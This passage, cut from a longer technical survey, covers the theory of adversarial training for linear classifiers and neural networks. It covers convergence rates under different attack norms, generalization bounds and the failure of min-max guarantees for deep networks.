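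| 2 | (0.28, 0.14), on the line to the centre | (0.89, 0.45) | 27° | 0.309 |
| ∞ | (0.25, 0), a corner of the square | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.250 |

An ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the second feature of (1/2, 1/4) to zero and still change the first by the full ε, so a positive weight on the second feature does not raise that point's robust score. An ℓ1 adversary has to divide ε between the features, so equal weights give the best protection.

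Under ℓ2 attack, the robust margin of every unit vector is its ordinary margin minus ε. The best direction is therefore the same for every ε, including ε = 0, so adversarial training approaches the same classifier as ordinary training. For other norms, the best direction usually depends on ε. In the example, the ℓ∞ direction is at 27 degrees when ε is close to zero, 21 degrees when ε = 0.1 and 0 degrees when ε is 0.25 or more. Li and colleagues note that as ε approaches γ_p, the direction approaches that of the classifier whose nearest example is farthest away in ℓp distance.

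The direction with the largest robust margin has the lowest loss only once the weight vector is long enough. Under ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1/4, the direction (1, 0) has a robust margin of 0.250, and the ℓ2 direction (0.89, 0.45) has 0.224. At length 10, the ℓ2 direction still has the lower loss because it gives the second point a higher score. At length 100, its loss is about seven times that of (1, 0). With a constant step size, the length grows only logarithmically, so it takes many steps before a slightly wrong direction has a higher loss.

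### A good margin comes early

A classifier can withstand the attack without having the best direction. For ℓ2 attacks and the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues prove that the robust loss falls at a rate of ln²t/t. Once the loss is below (ln 2)/N, no allowed change to a training example can make the classifier misclassify it, because one such mistake would add at least (ln 2)/N to the average. The number of steps needed is at most polynomial in N and 1/(γ_2 − ε). They prove a similar bound for updates that use one randomly chosen example at a time.

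A simpler algorithm shows where a polynomial bound can come from. The perceptron changes its weights only when it finds a mistake. In the adversarial version of Charles and colleagues, it looks for an example whose robust score is zero or negative and adds that example, with its worst ℓ2 change and multiplied by its label, to w. Suppose every input has length at most 1. Each update moves w at least γ_2 − ε along the best direction. It also adds at most (1 + ε)² to the squared length of w, since the score of the added example was not positive. After T updates, the movement along the best direction is at least T(γ_2 − ε), but it cannot exceed the length of w, which is at most √T(1 + ε). Hence

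T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ_2 − ε))².

With γ_2 = 1 and ε = 0.5, the algorithm stops after at most nine updates.

Ordinary training can take exponentially longer than adversarial training to reach the same margin. Charles and colleagues show this with a single example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and starting weights (0, c). Gradient descent on the unaltered example never changes the second weight, while the first grows like ln t after t steps. With c = 10 and a step size of 1, it takes about 900 million steps to reach a margin of 0.9. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 0.9 takes 13 steps, because the worst-case perturbation always points opposite to w, which shrinks the useless second weight. The poor starting point exaggerates the difference, since ordinary training from w = 0 would find the best direction after one step.

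### How fast the direction converges

Li and colleagues prove convergence in direction for general attack norms, using the exponential loss e^(−z), where z is the score. They measure the error as 1 minus the cosine of the angle to the best direction and bound it by a multiple of ln N/ln t. The Euclidean distance between two unit vectors is the square root of twice this error, so for a fixed dataset their bound corresponds to a distance of order 1/√(ln t).

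Under ℓ2 attack, choosing ε according to the planned number of steps T gives a much faster rate. If the examples nearest the decision boundary span the whole input space, the part of w perpendicular to the best direction stays bounded, so the angle between w and that direction shrinks as fast as w grows. The growth formula above contains 1/γ, so a smaller robust margin makes the weights grow faster in the long run. Setting ε so that this margin, γ_2 − ε, is roughly 1/√T makes the length of w reach about √T instead of ln T, and the error then falls roughly like 1/√T.

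This choice requires knowing γ_2 very accurately before training. It also leaves so little robust margin that the bound on the robust loss at step T is no longer small, although the loss on unaltered examples falls almost like e^(−√T). The method relies on the limiting direction staying the same when ε changes, which holds for ℓ2 but usually not for other norms.

Li and colleagues require small steps, and Feng and Paudice note that under ℓ∞ Li and colleagues' upper limit on step size can be exponentially small in √d. Feng and Paudice's ℓ∞ rate of ln ln t/ln t, measured as a distance, holds without this restriction. They prove that the part of w perpendicular to the best direction grows no faster than ln ln t. Large steps can overshoot, but the gradient shrinks fast enough that the squared step lengths have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of overshooting.

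The two-point dataset shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. Once both weights are positive, the attack lowers every feature by 1/4, so the robust scores are w_1/4 for the first point and (w_1 + w_2)/4 for the second. Both points increase w_1, but only the second increases w_2, and its effect weakens as its score rises. e^(w_1/4) grows in proportion to t, while e^(w_2/4) gains an amount of order 1/t per step and so grows like ln t. Up to constants, w_1 is therefore 4 ln t and w_2 is 4 ln ln t.

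With steps of size 1, the weights after a million steps are about (45, 9), which is 12 degrees from the best direction, although the robust loss is already below 0.00002. Reaching 5 degrees would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps. This slow convergence has little practical effect here, because the robust margin at an angle θ on this side of the best direction is cos(θ)/4, which at 12 degrees is only about 2% below its maximum.

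### Dividing the step by the loss

*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) removes the main cause of the slow growth by using normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient of the exponential loss by the current loss. (This is not the group that introduced FOSC.) If γ is the largest robust margin, every step of size η then moves w at least ηγ along the best direction, so the weights grow in proportion to T instead of ln T.

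On the two-point dataset under ℓ∞ attack, a million normalised steps of size 1 give a weight vector of about (250,000, 44), which points 0.01 degrees away from the best direction. The second weight still grows, but only logarithmically.

The table collects the rates, leaving out factors that depend on the margin and, in most rows, the step size.

| Source | Attack norm | Loss | Step rule | Quantity | Rate |
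|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | p = 2 | logistic | small constant steps | robust loss | ln²t/t |
| Li and colleagues | general p | exponential | small constant steps | 1 − cosine | ln N/ln t |
| Li and colleagues | p = 2 | exponential | small constant steps, ε chosen for T | 1 − cosine | about 1/√T |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 < p ≤ 2 | exponential | normalised steps | shortfall in robust margin | ln N/T |
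| Wang and colleagues | 1 < p ≤ 2 | exponential | accelerated | shortfall in robust margin | ln N/T² |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 < p < ∞ | exponential | accelerated | shortfall in robust margin | ln N/T |
| Feng and Paudice | p = ∞ | logistic | any constant step | distance between directions | ln ln t/ln t |
| Feng and Paudice | p = ∞ | logistic | any constant step | robust loss on a fixed dataset | about 1/t |

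The accelerated methods add a form of momentum. Margin rates look better than direction rates partly because a small shortfall in margin is easier to reach than an equally small error in direction. In their results without an attack, Wang and colleagues find that the error in direction is typically the square root of the shortfall in margin, so a margin rate of 1/T corresponds to a direction rate of 1/√T.

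### Training as a game

Wang and colleagues derive these rates by rewriting training as a repeated game. Without an attack, the game has two players. One chooses weights w of length at most 1, and the other chooses probabilities π_1, …, π_N for the training examples. The weight player receives

Σ_i π_i y_i(w·x_i),

and the example player tries to make this as small as possible. The example player can always put probability 1 on the example with the lowest score, so the most that w can guarantee is the largest ordinary margin, γ_2.

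Gradient descent on the exponential loss has this structure. Its gradient weights each example by e^(−y_i(w·x_i)), and dividing by the loss turns these weights into probabilities. Examples with low scores y_i(w·x_i) get high probabilities, much as they would from a player trying to reduce the payoff. The weight player then moves w in the direction of the weighted average of the examples.

The next ingredient is regret, the difference between a player's total payoff over T rounds and what the best fixed choice would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. The max-margin w would have earned at least γ_2 in every round, so the weight player's total is at least Tγ_2 minus its regret. The example player's best fixed choice is the example with the lowest score under the average weights w̄. The weight player's total is therefore at most T times that score plus the example player's regret.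 Together, these two bounds give

min over i of y_i(w̄·x_i) ≥ γ_2 − (sum of the two regrets)/T.

Players who must prepare for any opponent can have regret of order √T, which gives a convergence rate of only 1/√T. Here each player faces a known algorithm whose moves are much more predictable. In the regularised game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the combined regret is small enough to give rates of order 1/T or better.

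An attack adds N players, one for each example, who choose the changes δ_i. The weight player's payoff becomes Σ_i π_i y_i w·(x_i + δ_i), which multiplies the choices of three kinds of player, so the two-player proof no longer applies. For normalised gradient descent, standard regret bounds would allow the average regret to grow without limit, but Wang and colleagues prove a tighter bound for this game. It implies that adversarial training of linear classifiers can match the best known rates for ordinary training when p is between 1 and 2.

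These theorems exclude p = 1 and p = ∞, and Feng and Paudice confirm that the analysis does not extend to ℓ∞. The weights still grow linearly in those cases, so the obstacle is probably that the worst perturbation can change abruptly. For finite p above 2, the worst perturbation is less unstable, which is consistent with the slower accelerated rate.

The convergence guarantee excludes p = ∞, and although it holds for every finite p, it can become useless as p approaches infinity. In practice, a large finite p can behave much like p = ∞. For CIFAR-10 images, the ℓp norm with p = 1,000 exceeds the ℓ∞ norm by at most 0.8%. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on four points in the plane for 500,000 steps with each norm, the errors in direction differed only slightly. But at p = 1,000, their theoretical limit on the step size has a term of order d^501 in its denominator, whereas the experiment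 used steps of 0.1.

### Why ℓ∞ has no uniform rate for the loss

For ℓ2 attacks, the bound of Charles and colleagues depends on the inputs only through their maximum length and the robust margin γ_2 − ε, with no explicit dependence on the dimension. Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent with constant steps has no comparable guarantee, because for any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice can construct a dataset that keeps the loss high for all T steps. Their construction works for every step size and every ε between 0 and 2.

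The dataset contains a single example with label +1,

x = (2, 1/K, …, 1/K), where K = 4T².

There are K² small features, so the example has length √5 for every T. Each small feature is below ε, so the adversary can reverse its sign. The best direction puts all the weight on the first feature, and the robust margin is 2 − ε. The difficulty can't be seen from the length of the input or the margin.

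With T = 1,000 and ε = 1, there are 1.6 × 10¹³ small features. At w = 0 no change affects the score, so the first step uses the unaltered example and makes every small weight slightly positive. The adversary then subtracts 1 from every feature. Unless the step size is tiny, the next step moves each small weight past zero to about −η. The adversary then reverses its change, and the following step moves the weights back. Each small weight has little effect alone, but the attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖_1, which adds up the absolute values of all of them.

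Feng and Paudice show that for large steps, the first feature adds at most 4ηT to the robust score, while the small features together subtract at least ηεT²/2. In this example, the two bounds are 4,000η and 500,000η, so the robust score is negative and the adversary can make the classifier misclassify the example.

Small steps avoid the oscillation but make too little progress. If η is below about 0.0001, then after 1,000 steps the robust score is still below 0.39 and the loss is above 0.51, compared with 0.69 at the start.

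This lower bound is compatible with the rate of about 1/t in the table because the two results take their limits in a different order. On any fixed dataset, the robust loss approaches zero and the 1/t rate eventually applies, but the rate's constant depends on ε√d, which is about 4εT² in the construction. Every larger T requires a new dataset with more features, so no single T is large enough for all of them. The result for a fixed dataset also allows the loss to rise temporarily, and Feng and Paudice show that on each of these datasets it rises from one step to the next infinitely often.

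For ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, earlier work cited by Feng and Paudice shows that a constant step size proportional to T can reduce the loss to about 1/T². The oscillation under ℓ∞ comes from the kink in ‖w‖_1 where a weight is zero. The lower bound therefore applies to plain gradient descent with constant steps, and does not rule out methods that handle the kink separately, such as the constrained formulation of Ribeiro and colleagues. A dataset with trillions of tiny, identical features is also far from typical, although an ℓ∞ adversary is most effective when there are many weak features.

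### Matching the optimiser to the attack

The Euclidean norm enters the mixed-norm margin only because gradient descent uses it to measure steps. Steepest descent generalises gradient descent by measuring step size in some other norm and choosing the step of a given size that most lowers the linearised loss. Wang and colleagues recount that, on separable data without an attack, steepest descent approaches the direction with the largest margin, with the weights measured in that same norm. Mirror descent can also be adapted to different norms.

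This suggests measuring the weights with ‖w‖_q, the dual of the attack norm. The robust margin is then the smallest y_i(w·x_i)/‖w‖_q minus the attack radius ε. Because ε is now subtracted as a constant, the best direction no longer depends on it. The best direction is the one that withstands the largest ℓp attack on the training examples. An optimiser whose geometry matches this norm would therefore converge to the same classifier with or without adversarial training, as gradient descent does under ℓ2 attack.

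For an ℓ∞ adversary, the matching norm for the weights is ℓ1, and steepest descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. On the two-point dataset, this is always the first weight, even when training uses no attack. The optimiser moves along (1, 0) from the first step and produces a classifier that withstands any ℓ∞ attack of radius below 0.5. The classifier that ordinary gradient descent approaches withstands attacks only up to radius 0.42. Adversarial training by gradient descent with ε = 0.1 raises this to 0.43, and reaches 0.5 only when ε is at least 0.25.

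AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adjusting one weight at a time, has the same geometry. Wang and colleagues cite a rate of 1/√T for its convergence to the largest margin with weights measured in ℓ1. For a linear classifier, this margin determines robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, even though AdaBoost was not designed with an adversary in mind.

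## What does the norm cost on noisy data and on new data?

The rates in the last two sections are for the robust loss on the training examples, and a low robust training loss does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Under attack, its accuracy was about 96% on the training images but only 47% on the test images.

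The gap arises because training fits the weights to the same examples used to compute R. Suppose training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. A classifier could then give the right label everywhere within ε of a training image and a wrong label everywhere else. Its robust error on the training set would be zero, but it would misclassify every new image farther than ε from all the training images. A guarantee for new data therefore has to limit which classifiers training can produce.

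### The extra term for linear classifiers

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random noise. Give each of the N training examples a random sign σ_i, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and find the classifier that maximises the average of σ_i times its score on example i. The complexity is the expected value of this maximum. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard theorem that Yin and colleagues apply to robust losses implies that, with probability at least 95%, every classifier in the set satisfies

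expected robust loss ≤ robust training loss + 2C + 4.1/√N,

where C is the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses. With 50,000 training examples the last term is 0.018, so the bound's usefulness depends on C. If the loss never changes faster than the score, C is at most the complexity of the robust scores, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, calculate that complexity for linear classifiers with ‖w‖_r ≤ W, where the exponent r need not match the attack. Let u be the average of σ_i y_i x_i and v the average of the signs σ_i. The complexity is then the expected value of

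max over ‖w‖_r ≤ W of w·u − εv‖w‖_q.

The first term alone gives the complexity without an attack. The second can add to the maximum only when v is negative, and it adds most when ‖w‖_q is as large as possible. Since v is as likely to be negative as positive and its average size is at most 1/√N, the expected addition is at most ε/(2√N) times the largest ‖w‖_q. By the inequality between norms that relates budgets at equal ε, that largest value is W·max(1, d^(1−1/p−1/r)). The attack therefore adds at most

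εW·max(1, d^(1−1/p−1/r)) / (2√N).

This upper bound is too large by a factor of at most about 2.4, because Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the robust complexity is at least the ordinary complexity and at least 1/√2 times the extra term.

The extra term does not depend on the dimension d when r is at most q. With r = 2, the exponent of d is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for an ℓ2 attack and 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 1/2 for an ℓ∞ attack. With r = 1, the exponent is 0 for an ℓ∞ attack. The table gives the extra term at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, with W = 1 and N = 50,000.

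| Limit on the weights | Attack | Dimension factor | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | √d, about 55 | 0.0039 |
| ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 1 | 0.00007 |

The third row has a much smaller extra term than the second, but it covers a much smaller set of classifiers. A weight vector with 3,072 equal entries and Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of about 55. Including it would mean raising W to 55, which brings the extra term back to 0.0039. An ℓ1 limit helps when a few features are enough to classify well. Yin and colleagues, who proved the ℓ∞ case, found in experiments that an ℓ1 penalty could reduce the gap between training and test error under attack. They also found that the gap grew with the number of features.

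The extra term is also small beside the ordinary one. For mid-grey CIFAR-10 images and ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, the ordinary complexity bound is 27.7/√N, and an ℓ∞ attack adds 0.87/√N, or about 3%. A term this small cannot explain the drop from 96% to 47%, but the network in that example was not linear, and the available bounds for networks are much weaker. For one hidden layer, the bound of Awasthi and colleagues contains the same dimension factor and another that grows like the square root of d times the number of hidden units. With 100 hidden units and d = 3,072, the second factor is about 1,050. Dividing by √50,000 gives 4.7, which must still be multiplied by the sizes of the weights and inputs. Unless the weights are tiny, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

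Other measures of the attack's effect on generalization give different answers. Yin and colleagues cite a result from Schmidt and colleagues on telling apart two spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy takes a number proportional to √d. They also cite a finding by Cullina and colleagues that an attack does not increase linear classifiers' VC dimension, an older measure of complexity. These findings are compatible because the VC dimension of linear classifiers is already about d, so a bound based on it requires more data in high dimension with or without an attack.

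### Halfspaces with noisy labels

The margin results in the previous section assume robustly separable data. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) drops this assumption and studies how close adversarial training gets to OPT, the lowest robust error of any halfspace (linear classifier). Robust error is the probability that some allowed change to a new example makes the classifier mislabel it. OPT can be well above zero because the labels may depend on the inputs in any way.

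Zou and colleagues cite a proof that, without some assumption about the inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, even with no adversary. They assume that when the inputs are projected onto any plane, the density is at most some constant everywhere and at least some positive constant within a constant distance of the origin. The upper bound prevents the inputs from concentrating near a decision boundary. The lower bound guarantees that some inputs lie close enough to every boundary through the origin for an attack to push them across, so OPT is at least proportional to ε.

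Their first algorithm is adversarial training from w = 0 with the cross-entropy loss. Each step uses all the training examples and their exact worst-case changes. For p ≥ 2 and enough data, at least one of the iterates has a robust error of order

d^(1/4 − 1/(2p)) √OPT + d^(1/2 − 1/p) OPT,

apart from logarithmic factors. Under ℓ2 this is √OPT, and under ℓ∞ it is d^(1/4)√OPT + √d·OPT.

The square root comes from a compromise over the length of the weights. Take the best halfspace v, scaled so that ‖v‖_q = 1, and multiply it by a number ρ. Cross-entropy grows linearly with the size of a mistake, so the fraction OPT of examples that v gets wrong under attack can add a loss of order ρ·OPT. Correctly classified examples with robust scores below some small γ add at most a constant each. The rest add very little once ρ is somewhat larger than 1/γ. Ignoring logarithms, the robust loss is therefore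 at most of order

OPT/γ + the probability that |v·x| ≤ ε + γ.

Under ℓ2, this probability is proportional to ε + γ, and ε is at most of order OPT, so choosing γ = √OPT makes the probability of order √OPT. Training reaches a robust loss of about this order, which bounds the robust error from above.

### The source of the dimension factor under ℓ∞

The inputs with |v·x| ≤ γ form a slab around the decision boundary with Euclidean half-width γ/‖v‖_2. Under ℓ2, ‖v‖_2 is 1. Under ℓ∞, v is scaled so that ‖v‖_1 is 1, and if all the weights are equal, ‖v‖_2 is 1/√d. The slab is then √d times as wide and can contain up to about √d times as many inputs. The bound becomes OPT/γ + √d(γ + OPT), and the best γ is about √OPT/d^(1/4), which produces both dimension factors. If the best halfspace uses only k features, k replaces d by the same argument.

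These factors can push the error bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing. With d = 3,072 and all constants set to 1, the ℓ∞ bound is below 1 only if OPT is below about 0.7%. Suppose every input, including those on the wrong side, lies at least γ_0 from the best boundary in the attack norm. Then the slab contains no inputs for small enough γ, and Zou and colleagues prove a robust error of order OPT/(νγ_0) for a radius of (1 − ν)γ_0, again ignoring logarithms. This bound has no dimension factor for any p ≥ 2.

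The cross-entropy theorem also requires ‖x‖_p ≤ 1, which limits the ℓ2 result. Under ℓ∞, data spread evenly over a cube satisfy all the assumptions. Under ℓ2, inputs of length at most 1 have an average squared coordinate of at most 1/d, so the density of some projection onto a plane must reach at least about d/25. The upper limit on the density must therefore grow with d. A standard Gaussian, which Zou and colleagues name as an example, meets the density conditions but not the length limit.

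The second algorithm replaces cross-entropy with a sigmoidal loss, which levels off at 2 for badly misclassified examples, so mislabelled inputs far from the boundary cannot dominate the gradient. However, this loss is not convex. Each step uses one new example and ends by projecting the weights onto the set with ‖w‖_q = 1. The theorem drops the length limit but requires inputs with mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

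| Loss | Robust error, p = 2 | Robust error, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | √OPT | d^(1/4)√OPT + √d·OPT |
| Sigmoidal | OPT | between OPT and d^(1/4)·OPT |

With the sigmoidal loss, the ℓ∞ bound is best when the optimal weights are spread evenly and worst when they are concentrated on one feature, the reverse of cross-entropy. Under ℓ∞, the theorem also requires the radius to be at most of order d^(−3/4) and the best robust halfspace's error on unaltered inputs to be at most of order ε/d. For d = 3,072 and constants of 1, the radius limit is about 0.0024 and the error limit is below one in a million, which leaves almost no room for label noise. Under ℓ2, the radius only has to be below a constant and the error on unaltered inputs below a multiple of ε.

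A better analysis or algorithm might remove the factor of d^(1/4) lost under ℓ∞, because Zou and colleagues do not show that every training method must lose it. When they call the dimension dependence unavoidable in the worst case, they mean the probability of the slab, not the error of the trained classifier. The lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues does not rule out an improvement either, because it describes how well a whole set of classifiers can fit noise, and the classifier that training selects may generalise much better than the set as a whole.

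### Exact learning curves under ℓ2

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, predicts the loss at a given step of stochastic gradient descent. Upper bounds with unspecified constants don't give this value. Each step updates the weights using one new example and its exact worst-case ℓ2 change, so the predicted loss is the expected robust loss on new data. The model's output depends on the input x only through w·x, where w is the weight vector, as in least squares and logistic regression. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, and the labels are either the class or a function of w°·x plus noise, where w° is a fixed vector unknown to the learner.

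As the dimension d grows, the randomness of individual examples averages out, so the robust loss follows a system of differential equations in which one unit of time corresponds to d training steps. The equations track the component of the weights w along each principal direction of the data. Over any fixed period in which the weights stay bounded and away from zero, the theorem bounds the gap between the actual and predicted loss by a constant times d^(−a), for any a below 1/2. A hundredfold increase in d therefore shrinks this bound almost tenfold.

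Least squares on a single Gaussian class centred at zero shows what the attack does to training. Let m be the root-mean-square prediction error. Averaging half the squared robust residual, (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_2)²/2, over the Gaussian inputs gives

½m² + cεm‖w‖_2 + ½ε²‖w‖_2², where c = √(2/π), about 0.80.

The average direction of each update matches that of ridge regression with a changing step size and a changing penalty. The attack multiplies the step size by 1 + cε‖w‖_2/m, and the penalty is

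λ = (ε² + cεm/‖w‖_2) / (1 + cε‖w‖_2/m).

The penalty is strong while the error is large compared with the weights. As the error falls, the penalty weakens and the effective step grows. Sabelli proves that the weights approach a ridge solution if the ratio ‖w‖_2/m converges, but only simulations support that premise.

With noiseless labels, very small steps and inputs that have variance 1 in every direction, training recovers w° exactly when the radius ε is at most 0.80, shrinks the weights when ε is between 0.80 and 1.25, and drives them to zero when ε is 1.25 or more. At ε = 1 it returns half of w°. Ribeiro and colleagues found similar thresholds on fixed training sets. At d = 3,072 a typical input has length 55, so a change of about 2% of that length is enough to make zero weights optimal.

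In noiseless least squares without an adversary, any constant step size below a fixed threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Under attack, the largest step size that does this shrinks to zero near the robust optimum, so no constant step size guarantees steady progress all the way there.

In Sabelli's plots, the simulated robust loss approaches the predicted curve as the dimension rises, for both least squares and two-class logistic regression. The agreement is also close for two idealised schedules that choose each step size from the current weights. The theorem does not formally cover these schedules, and using them requires knowing the data distribution.

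The analysis covers only ℓ2 attacks, so it does not compare norms. The worst ℓ2 change is always parallel to w, so its effect can be written in terms of ‖w‖_2 and a few other summary quantities. The worst ℓ∞ change depends on the sign of every weight, and the equations do not include those signs.

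## Why do convex-concave guarantees not carry over to deep networks?

Most guarantees for linear classifiers rely on a loss that is convex in the weights and an attack that finds an exact worst-case input change. Deep network training has neither. Without an exact attack, general min-max theorems would need the loss to be concave in the input change, and a deep network's loss is not.

### Non-convexity in the weights

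A network with two ReLU units and no biases computes the score

f(x) = a_1 max(0, b_1x) + a_2 max(0, b_2x).

With (a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2) = (1, 1, −1, −1), the score is f(x) = x. Swapping the two units gives the weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), which compute the same function. Halfway between these two weight vectors, every weight is zero and the network outputs 0 for every input.

Consider the two-layer linear network f(x) = w₁w₂x, with training examples x = 1 labeled +1 and x = −1 labeled −1, and an adversary that can move each input by up to 0.5. The robust logistic loss is 0.474 at the weight vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0.693 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex in the weights. The midpoint is also a stationary point, because the partial derivative with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero therefore stays there,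 even though (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have lower loss.

Ordinary training of networks is also non-convex in the weights, but it still has a weaker guarantee. If the loss is smooth, every short enough gradient step lowers it by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. The loss cannot fall forever, so the gradient must eventually become small. Robust training can therefore realistically aim for a stationary point rather than the robust optimum. Whether it can reach one depends on how the loss varies with the input.

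### Non-concavity in the input

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when the objective is non-convex for the minimiser but concave for the maximiser. The fastest rates usually require strong concavity, which means a minimum amount of downward curvature in the perturbation δ. Cross-entropy on a ReLU network tends to curve upward in δ, as the logistic loss of a linear classifier does.

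A network with several classes outputs one number z_j per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities π_j proportional to e^(z_j). The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

L = ln(Σ_j e^(z_j)) − z_y.

Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the logits is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Inside a region where the network is linear, the logits are Jx plus a constant, where J is the matrix of their slopes. The second derivatives with respect to the input are therefore

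Jᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)J.

If the input moves in a direction u, the logits change at the rates v = Ju, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is

Σ_j π_j v_j² − (Σ_j π_j v_j)².

This second derivative is the variance of the rates v_j when class j has probability π_j, so it is never negative. It is zero only if every logit changes at the same rate, in which case the probabilities and the loss stay constant. Cross-entropy is therefore convex in the input inside each linear region. It is concave only where it is constant, so it is not strongly concave in any region.

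The boundaries between regions can still create peaks. Consider a network with three ReLU units whose score for the correct class, as a function of a one-dimensional change δ between −1 and 1, is

f(δ) = 1 − max(0, δ) + 2 max(0, δ − 0.5) − 2 max(0, −δ).

| Change δ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score f | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Logistic loss | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.387 | 0.313 |

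For δ between 0 and 0.5, the network is linear and the loss is convex. The loss at δ = 0.25 is 0.387, slightly below 0.394, the average of its values at 0 and 0.5. At δ = 0.5 the slope changes sign and the loss has a local maximum. Gradient ascent with small steps from any positive δ ends near this maximum, where the network still classifies the input correctly. From any negative δ, gradient ascent ends at δ = −1, where the loss is almost three times as high and the network misclassifies the input.

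If the network uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, the second derivatives of the loss contain an extra term from the curvature of the logits. This term can be negative, so the loss can be concave in places, but it is not guaranteed to be concave over the whole perturbation budget.

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss of trained networks is not concave in the perturbation. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ℓ∞ ball and at angles of nearly 90 degrees to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss was convex and dipped between the ends, which a concave loss cannot do.

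The final losses for each image were still very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough in practice. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, and random restarts would probably miss a maximum that only a tiny share of starting points lead to.

### The order of minimum and maximum

For any objective, the learner does at least as well by moving second as by moving first, so

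min over θ of max over δ ≥ max over δ of min over θ.

For convex-concave objectives on bounded, closed convex sets, the two sides are equal and a saddle point exists. The exchange fails for the loss (θ − δ)², and it fails in the same way for a very small network. Let its score be

f(x) = 1 − max(0, x − θ) − max(0, θ − x) = 1 − |x − θ|,

where the only trainable parameter, θ, lies between −1 and 1. The single training example is x = 0 with label +1, and the adversary can move it by up to 1.

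A learner who moves first does best with θ = 0. The adversary responds with δ = 1 or δ = −1, which gives a score of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.693. A learner who knows δ first chooses θ = δ, which gives a score of 1 and a loss of 0.313. No saddle point exists, because the learner's best θ equals δ, while the adversary's best δ is always at least 1 away from θ. The loss is convex in θ for every δ, so the lack of concavity in δ is enough here to prevent swapping the minimum and maximum.

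Fully refitting the model to each new attack makes θ alternate between 1 and −1, with a robust loss of 1.313 each time. The linear classifiers studied by Balcan and colleagues cycled similarly, but that game had an equilibrium, which this one lacks.

Averaging the iterates, which rescues gradient descent-ascent in convex-concave problems, relies on three properties that networks lack:

- The loss at the average attack must be at least the average loss. In the example, the average of −1 and 1 is 0, which is the weakest possible attack on θ = 0.
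- The loss at the average weights must be at most the average loss. This holds for θ in the example, where averaging −1 and 1 gives the robust optimum. It fails for the two-unit network, where averaging two good weight vectors gives a useless one.
- Gradient ascent must do nearly as well over time as the best fixed attack. On the three-unit network, ascent from a positive δ gets a loss of at most 0.474 in every round, while the fixed attack δ = −1 gets 1.313.

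In theory, randomisation can make it valid again to swap the minimum and maximum. If the adversary picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the learner's best choice is θ = 0, even if it knows the probabilities, and the expected loss is again 0.693. When the loss is not convex in the weights, the learner may also have to randomise by drawing a network at random for each prediction, but standard adversarial training produces a single network.

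### When a worst-case gradient raises the loss

As the linear case showed, a training step can raise the robust loss even when the attack finds an exact worst-case change. Mądry and colleagues justified the training step by a corollary of Danskin's theorem. Under this corollary, if δ* is a worst-case change and the loss at x + δ* has a nonzero gradient with respect to θ, a step against that gradient lowers the robust loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample and showed that the robust loss can rise whatever the learning rate.

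By Danskin's theorem, the slope of the robust loss in a direction h is the largest value of h·∇L over all worst-case changes, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to θ. The proof sets h to the gradient g at one worst-case change and correctly shows that the loss rises along g. The error is in concluding that the loss must therefore fall along −g. At a kink, the loss can rise in both directions, because the slope along −g is the largest value of −g·∇L, which is positive if any other worst-case change has a gradient more than 90 degrees from g.

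Cevher, a co-author of the counterexample paper, gives a one-line example in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). The maximum of wδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |w|. At w = 0, every δ is a worst-case change. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to w, but moving w in the direction −1 raises |w|. No direction could have lowered the loss here, since w = 0 is already the minimum.

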